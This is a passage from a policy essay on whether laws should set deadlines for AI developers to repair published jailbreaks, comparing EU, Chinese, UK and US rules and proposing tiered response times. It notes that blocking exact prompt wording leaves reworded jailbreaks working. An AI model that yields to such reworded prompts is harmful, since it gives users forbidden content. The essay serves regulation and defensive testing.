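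Belli is right that outsiders need to check the results, though the EU can now do this by testing models itself. Fixed definitions of safety are harder to defend because a model's refusals, unlike the amount of a poison in food, can change with the wording of a request. China's refusal test shows how little a fixed question bank can reveal. Inspectors would learn more by trying new attacks, as the UK institute does, than by repeating a published test.

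### Should the law set a deadline for repairs?

None of these laws gives a developer a fixed number of days to fix a jailbreak. China came closest with the April 2023 draft of its measures, which gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce the same forbidden content again, but the final version dropped the deadline.

Rules on related problems often set deadlines. EU law gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. A 2021 federal directive usually gave US civilian agencies two weeks to patch newly discovered software flaws that attackers were using.

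The main argument for a deadline is that some developers have acted slowly without one, as with the long-lived prompts of 2023 and Mindgard's reports in 2026. The developer of a closed model has no technical reason to take months to respond to a dangerous public prompt. A deadline would also help researchers agree on an embargo and give courts a standard for a reasonable response.

A law could require a company to respond to a particular published jailbreak without requiring it to prevent every future one. The usual objection, that no developer can promise full resistance, is true but doesn't apply to such a rule. Carmakers can't promise that no part will ever fail, yet they have to recall cars with a known dangerous defect.

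A more serious difficulty is deciding when a jailbreak counts as fixed. A platform can prove that it has deleted an image, but a developer that blocks only the exact words of a posted prompt may meet the deadline while a slightly reworded version still works, as happened with ChatGPT's violent images. The law would need to set a maximum success rate, as an embargo agreement does, and someone other than the developer would have to write the reworded prompts for the test. Because rushed fixes tend to block harmless requests, the law should also limit how often that happens, as China's standard does.

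Speed also matters less than it may seem. Suppose the number of people using a posted prompt halves every week. If the developer takes four weeks to block it, about 94% of the total use has already happened. If the developer takes one week, 50% has. Cutting the repair time from four weeks to one therefore prevents a little under half of the misuse. That is well worth doing for a prompt that produces weapons information, but for one that produces insults, it may not justify the false positives from a rushed classifier.

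The Code of Practice already puts some indirect pressure on developers to fix jailbreaks. Signatories promise not to delay or block publication by independent evaluators for more than 30 business days after learning of their findings, so a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment has to fix the jailbreak by then. But the Code allows a longer delay when publication would materially increase a systemic risk, so the pressure is weakest for weapons jailbreaks. It is also unclear whether the promise protects bounty participants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

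The most workable rule would set a deadline for responding and give developers some choice in how they respond. If a jailbreak gives broad, reliable help with weapons, the developer might have three days to block it, restrict the affected feature or explain to the regulator why neither is possible. The developer could then have a month to make a better repair, which outside testers would check. A longer deadline would be enough for hateful output, with priority for prompts that people are using against identifiable victims.

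Such a rule cannot work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. For those models, the law can only require better testing before release.
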